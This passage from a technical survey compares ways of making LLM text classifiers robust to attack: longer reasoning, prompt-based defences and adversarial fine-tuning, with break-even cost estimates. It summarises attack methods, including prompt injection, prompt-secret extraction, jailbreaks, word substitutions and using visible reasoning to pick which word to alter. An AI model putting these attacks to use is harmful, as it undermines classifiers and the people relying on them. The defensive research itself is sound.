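One attack method filled the section with many examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a language model that proposed up to 25 attacks and learned from its failures. A third optimised embeddings directly, much as in continuous adversarial training. In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some, it rose at first, because the model needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's request.

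More reasoning did not reliably help when the rules were ambiguous. When the model had to refuse requests that broke a content policy, the attacker could often word a request so that answering it did not clearly break the policy. Many edited texts are ambiguous in a similar way. If an attacker changes "a story powerful enough" to "a story pompous enough", reasoning cannot establish that the writer meant to praise the film.

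Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for safe behaviour under attack. Clear rules have to exist, and the model has to separate the parts of its context, know the rules, and apply them to unusual cases. Their experiments concern only the last condition. In the maths tests, the model could succeed by ignoring the attacker's section. An LLM classifier can't do this with an attacked review, because the altered words are part of the text it has to judge.

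McDonald and colleagues' closest test to text classification used images altered to cause wrong labels. They report that these images fooled a version of o1 with vision 46% of the time, and still 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. Extra reasoning helped much less than in the maths tests.

### The dispute over visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set budgets of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. If a model reached the budget, they cut off its reasoning and asked for the final answer. If it stopped early, they added "Wait" to make it continue.

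When Wu and colleagues counted only final answers, more reasoning again helped against prompt injection. The model QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the injected instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. They attribute most of this improvement to the prompts, which explicitly told the model to ignore other instructions. Longer reasoning gave it more opportunity to notice and apply that rule. The model also became better at keeping a secret in its prompt, from about 60% to 80% of the time. Robustness to harmful requests hardly changed.

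The result reversed when they examined the reasoning itself. They now counted an attack as successful if forbidden content appeared anywhere in the reasoning, whatever the final answer was. By this measure, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B to prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. A simple calculation shows why. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something forbidden, the probability that this happens within $L$ tokens is at least

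$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000.

The two studies therefore agree about final answers and differ mainly in what they count as a failure. The favourable result is more relevant to LLM classifiers, because a classifier fails only if its final label is wrong, not if it considers "negative" in its reasoning before correctly answering "positive".

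Visible reasoning could also help an attacker by revealing which word to change. If the model's reasoning gives "spotless" as a reason to doubt the review, the attacker can target that word, whereas TextFooler needs one query per word to find it. Hiding the reasoning would remove this clue, but Wu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes reconstruct hidden reasoning with carefully written prompts. Some newer models reason in hidden states and write no intermediate text. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) attacks five such models with short prefixes, but on maths problems rather than text classification.

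### Reasoning may depend on existing robustness

McDonald and colleagues hypothesise that longer reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. This could explain why it works so well in some tests and so poorly in others. A model that misperceives the input may only repeat its error when it reasons for longer.

The researchers tested this with InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, an open reasoning model that reads images. The original model gained little robustness from more reasoning, but the gain was significant after they adversarially fine-tuned only the part that encodes images. When shown an attacked picture of a weevil, the fine-tuned model referred to the insect's characteristic snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The original model mentioned the snout four times, concluded that it was absent and gave the wrong answer. The researchers found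 the same pattern across models with different amounts of adversarial training, and report that model size did not explain it.

If the hypothesis also holds for text, reasoning should help most with edits that models have often met in training, such as common typos, and least with strings that split into unfamiliar tokens. Zhuo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Reasoner solved fewer maths problems as the number of invisible characters in them grew, which fits this prediction. However, they did not vary the amount of reasoning, and McDonald and colleagues used only images. A direct test would attack a text classifier with synonyms and typos at several reasoning budgets, before and after adversarial fine-tuning, and repeat the search for harmful edits in each condition.

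## The cost of fine-tuning compared with in-context defence

Reasoning, text repair and demonstrations add to the cost of every text the classifier labels. Adversarial fine-tuning costs a lot before deployment but adds almost nothing per text afterwards. Which is cheaper depends mainly on how many texts the classifier will label before its developers have to change the defence.

### The break-even number of queries

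The up-front cost of fine-tuning covers the search for attacked examples, the weight updates, new tests and redeployment. Developers may have to pay most of it again when a new attack family appears. An in-context defence adds prompt tokens and waiting time to every query, and text repair adds a second model call. Let $F_t$ and $F_c$ be the up-front costs of fine-tuning and of the in-context defence, and $c_t$ and $c_c$ their costs per query. The two totals are equal after

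$$N^* = \frac{F_t - F_c}{c_c - c_t}$$

queries. Beyond that number, fine-tuning is cheaper. If the fine-tuned model costs as much per query as the prompted one, or more, it never makes up for its higher up-front cost.

Computation can be measured in token-passes, where one token-pass means running one token through the model once. Suppose fine-tuning takes 10 billion token-passes, the in-context defence adds 4,000 prompt tokens and has no up-front cost, and both models are the same size. Then

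$$N^* = \frac{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}{4{,}000} = 2{,}500{,}000$$

A classifier that labels 100,000 texts a day reaches the break-even point of 2.5 million queries in 25 days. The 4,000 tokens are enough for a warning and about 65 demonstrations of 60 tokens each. The 10 billion token-passes cover about 35 rounds of the GCG training described earlier, with 300-token texts and 36 search steps. If the model can reuse its stored results for the unchanged part of each text, the same rounds take about 0.57 billion token-passes, and the break-even point falls to about 143,000 queries. Training on perturbed hidden states, which He and colleagues tested, could lower the break-even point by a similar amount.

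An in-context defence can also take substantial computation to set up. Yu and colleagues call DARD training-free and present it as an alternative to adversarial training, which they consider too resource-intensive for large language models. DARD avoids weight updates and the memory they need, but Yu and colleagues still had to attack 7,293 examples in three ways to build its pool. At an assumed 100 queries per attack and 600 tokens per query, those attacks take about 1.3 billion token-passes.

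### How the break-even point moves

The next table changes one assumption at a time. It weights cached and generated tokens by their price relative to ordinary input tokens, using the prices in the next subsection.

| Change to the example | Up-front cost, in token-passes | Extra cost per query, in input tokens | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 billion | 4,000 | 2.5 million queries |
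| Cached tokens cost 10% of the input price | 10 billion | 400 | 25 million queries |
| Cached tokens cost 5% of the input price | 10 billion | 200 | 50 million queries |
| The fine-tuned model is a tenth of the size | 1 billion | 4,270 | 234,000 queries |
| The prompted model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 10 billion | 9,000 | 1.1 million queries |
| The prompted model also writes 16,000 tokens of reasoning | 10 billion | 84,000 | 119,000 queries |
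| Developers retrain every month | 10 billion a month | 4,000 | 2.5 million queries a month |

With prompt caching, the provider stores its results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when the next prompt begins in the same way. This works well for a fixed warning or a fixed set of demonstrations placed before the text to be classified. Demonstrations retrieved separately for each text can't use the cache in this way, so eight of them at 60 tokens each cost more than 4,000 cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price.

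A smaller fine-tuned model is cheaper both to train and to query. In the table, processing a 300-token text with the small model costs as much as processing 30 tokens with the large one. Reasoning has a large effect on cost because providers charge five times as much for generated tokens as for input. Caching the prompt therefore helps little when the model generates reasoning tokens. With 1,000 reasoning tokens and the prompt cached at 10%, the break-even point is still only 1.9 million queries.

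With monthly retraining, fine-tuning in this case costs less than the in-context defence only if the classifier handles more than about 83,000 queries a day, however long it runs. But the in-context defence may also need new attacked examples each month, which would lower this threshold.

### Prices in November 2026

These prices are per million tokens and come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing*. The last two columns show the cost of adding 4,000 prompt tokens to each of a million queries.

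| Models | Input | Cached input | Output | Extra cost without caching | Extra cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $400 | $40 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $8,000 | $400 |

The cached figures leave out the charge for storing the prompt. Both companies charge 1.25 times the input price for the shortest storage period, which is five minutes at Anthropic and 30 minutes at OpenAI. This charge is negligible for a busy classifier. If a classifier receives only one text an hour, the stored prompt expires before the next text arrives, so caching costs more than not caching.

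If one round of adversarial fine-tuning costs $20,000, including staff time, it breaks even with an in-context defence on Luna or Haiku after 50 million queries without caching and 500 million with it. On Sol or Sonnet, the figures are 2.5 million and 50 million. These figures assume that processing the text itself costs the same with the fine-tuned model as with the in-context defence. At Luna's input price, 10 billion token-passes would cost $1,000, so for a cheap model most of the $20,000 would go to staff time for preparing, testing and deploying the new version.

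These figures go out of date quickly. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July, to $0.20 per million input tokens. Its successor costs $0.10. If fine-tuning still costs $20,000, the break-even point without caching rose from about 5 million queries before the cut to 50 million in November. Cached input has also become cheaper. OpenAI listed it at $0.20 for GPT-6 Sol in September and $0.10 for GPT-6.1 Sol in November.

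Haiku 5.5 also costs five times as much per token when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count towards that limit. A prompt with 1,600 demonstrations of 60 tokens each stays below the limit and costs about $0.001 per query when cached. Increasing the number of demonstrations by a quarter, to 2,000, puts the prompt over the limit and raises the cost sixfold, to about $0.006.

Fine-tuning through a provider can cost more per query than a long prompt. OpenAI charges $0.80 per million input tokens for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, eight times the price of GPT-6 Luna. For a million texts of 300 tokens, the fine-tuned model costs $240 in input tokens. Luna costs $70 for the same texts with 4,000 cached tokens of defence in each prompt, so fine-tuning would never recover its cost. Without caching, Luna costs $430, and fine-tuning could eventually recover its cost.

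Running the attacks would cost much more than updating the weights. Training GPT-4.1 mini on 9 million tokens costs $45, while attacking 10,000 texts of 300 tokens with 500 queries each uses 1.5 billion tokens, which cost $1,200 at the fine-tuned model's price.

### Costs that token prices leave out

Fine-tuning is not always possible. By August 2026, OpenAI had closed its fine-tuning platform to new users, although existing users could continue to train models for some months. Developers can fine-tune an open model instead, but then they have to run it or pay someone to do so. A graphics processor costs money even when idle, so fine-tuning is a poor choice for a classifier with little traffic.

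A developer can change a prompt within minutes of seeing a new attack, while fine-tuning requires enough examples of the attack, a training run and a new deployment. Both defences need testing before they go live, but a faulty prompt is easier to withdraw than a faulty fine-tuned model.

Extra prompt tokens delay the answer slightly, and caching reduces that delay. Reasoning adds a much longer delay because the model generates reasoning tokens one after another. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, 1,000 tokens take ten seconds and 16,000 take almost three minutes. Anthropic offers up to 2.5 times faster output on Claude Opus 5.5 at twice the price, but does not list this option for Haiku 5.5. Developers who can wait for results pay half price if they submit texts in batches. Batching suits a survey of customer reviews better than a spam filter.

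Errors can cost more than tokens. If a classifier makes errors on a share $\varepsilon$ of texts and each error costs $h$, the total cost of $N$ queries is

$$C(N) = F + N(c + \varepsilon h)$$

where $F$ is the up-front cost and $c$ the price of a query. On Luna, 4,000 cached tokens cost $0.00004. If an error costs one cent, a difference of 0.4 percentage points in the error rate costs just as much. The accuracy differences between defences in earlier sections were often several points.

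The same formula applies to attacked texts, but their error rate depends on attacks that developers have not yet seen. Neither type of defence has a clear advantage. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection, including four prompt templates and an adversarially trained model, and found that they generalised poorly as a group.

### Adapting after a few observed attacks

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared fine-tuning with prompting when developers have seen only a few examples of an attack. The attacks were jailbreaks, prompts that make a language model give harmful answers it would normally refuse. Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, checked each prompt before it reached the main model. The main models, all now old, were GPT-4o and smaller Llama 3 and Mistral models.

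The researchers used six attack strategies and gave each defence a few successful examples of every one. Another language model then generated 1,000 similar attacks per strategy. Five methods used this material:

- fine-tuning the guard on the attacks and on harmless prompts
- showing the guard the five attacks most similar to each new prompt
- adding a defensive text, written by a language model, to the end of each user's prompt
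- training a small classifier on prompt embeddings
- having a language model write text patterns to block

Fine-tuning worked best. With one observed example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% for the same strategies and 93.6% for altered versions of them. It also had the smallest effect on harmless prompts, though the researchers set the guard's threshold to keep its refusal rate unchanged. They note that the guard had probably never trained on prompts from the dataset used to measure refusals of harmless prompts, so fine-tuning may have helped partly by adapting it to that dataset.

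Comparing the fine-tuned guard with the guard given five demonstrations is especially useful because both used the same model and attacks. The comparison favours fine-tuning, which can learn from all the generated attacks, while only five fit into the prompt. On altered attacks, the guard with demonstrations lost less of its protection than the text patterns or the embedding classifier did.

With only the observed examples, fine-tuning left an average attack success rate of 12% across both test sets, and defensive text in the prompt did better. With 1,000 similar generated attacks per strategy, fine-tuning did better, reducing the rate to about 1.3%, while the defensive text barely improved.

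Generating attacks with a language model also takes much less compute than searching for each one. Suppose the 6,000 generated attacks and as many harmless prompts average 500 tokens each. Training on them three times takes about 54 million token-passes. If the 70-billion-parameter generator reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 for each attack, generation adds the equivalent of 79 million token-passes on the smaller guard. The total of 133 million equals the compute used by a 4,000-token prompt over about 33,000 queries, compared with 2.5 million queries in the first example.

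However, the generated attacks imitate ones developers have already seen. For their harder test, Peng and colleagues altered the known strategies but did not introduce a wholly new one, and they warn that attackers who know the defence might find ways around it. Their approach also depends on someone noticing successful attacks. For a spam filter, users' reports may be enough, and a few missed messages do little harm while developers prepare an update. Peng and colleagues consider the approach less suitable where a single failure could cause serious damage.

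### Trained heads on disguised inputs

*Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (Chen, Yang and Hayou, August 2026) seems at first to favour prompting. It tested classifiers that decide whether a user's request concerns mathematics, programming or general text. GPT-4o rewrote 500 maths problems to look like programming tasks, though the correct label was still "mathematics". The easy level changed the vocabulary, the medium level changed the structure and the hard level presented the problem as another kind of document, such as a bug report.

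| Classifier | Original problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head on Qwen3-32B, average of all token vectors | 86.9% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Trained head on Qwen3-32B, last token's vector | 96.8% | 61.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Statistics of Qwen3-32B's vector lengths | 97.9% | 92.3% | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-Nano, prompted | not reported | 93% | 64% | 34% |
| GPT-5, prompted | not reported | 98% | 98% | 64% |

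The trained heads failed on almost every problem with medium disguise, while GPT-5 recognised 98% of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the heads had learned to associate programming vocabulary with the programming label, so the added words changed how the heads classified the problems.

The table doesn't show that in-context defences are more robust than adversarial fine-tuning, because the heads had no adversarial training and GPT-5 had no defensive prompt. GPT-5 is also a different model from Qwen3-32B, and Chen and colleagues included it mainly to check that the levels differed in difficulty. The "training-free" methods in the title aren't prompts. They compare the model's internal vectors for a text with stored averages for each label. Rewriting a whole problem also changes far more than substituting a word.

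The study allows a fairer comparison on clean texts. In sorting maths problems into seven fields, Qwen3-32B averaged 78.7% accuracy with a trained head and 60.9% with a prompt. The prompt contained no demonstrations, and adding some might have narrowed the gap. However, a small fine-tuned model can be less dependable when the texts change. RoBERTa recognised every problem in a maths test set similar to its training data, but only 42% of the original, undisguised problems in the table.

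The study also compares the work needed to add a label. A prompted classifier needs only a new description, while a trained head needs retraining with examples of all the labels. Developers can store the vectors of old examples to avoid recomputing them. In a simulation with 1,000 labels on Qwen3-32B, the stored vectors took up about 20 gigabytes, while the head needed only 6 megabytes. If the language model already processes the text for another purpose, running the head adds almost no computation, whereas a separate prompted call processes the text again, along with the instructions.

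No published test seems to give adversarial fine-tuning and in-context defence the same model, total budget and held-out attacks. Yu and colleagues' comparison of DARD with fine-tuning comes closest for word substitutions, but it used an old model and no held-out attacks. A better test would search again for harmful edits against each finished defence and report the cost at several query counts.

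### Combining the two

Developers can change the prompt as soon as they notice an attack and fine-tune the model later. Peng and colleagues' results support this order, since the defensive text did better before they added generated attacks and fine-tuning did better afterwards. But they tested the methods separately, so it is unclear whether developers should keep the prompt after fine-tuning. A temporary prompt is cheap. At 100,000 queries a day, adding 4,000 tokens to each query on Luna for two weeks costs $560 without caching and about $56 with it.

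Using both defences permanently may give more protection than either alone. In the image tests described earlier, a warning helped the adversarially trained models but not the undefended model. Khan and P got their best results by combining fine-tuning with cleaning rules. Neither result shows how much protection a prompt would add to a classifier trained on word substitutions.

A small fine-tuned classifier can also label most texts and send only the uncertain ones to a prompted model. If 5% of texts go to a model that reads 4,300 tokens for each, this adds an average of 215 tokens per text, about a twentieth of what sending every text would add. Chen and colleagues describe earlier systems that work this way to save computation.

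Under attack, the weak point is deciding which texts are uncertain. The BERT classifier in the first example was almost 100% confident in its wrong label for "Spotless performance by the actor", so that text would not have been sent to the prompted model. Chen and colleagues also found that trained heads estimated uncertainty poorly when a request mixed mathematics and programming. Developers could also send the prompted model a random sample of the texts that the classifier labels confidently. Sampling 1% of texts adds an average of 43 tokens per text, and repeated differences between the two models' labels could reveal a new attack early enough to collect examples for the next round of fine-tuning.
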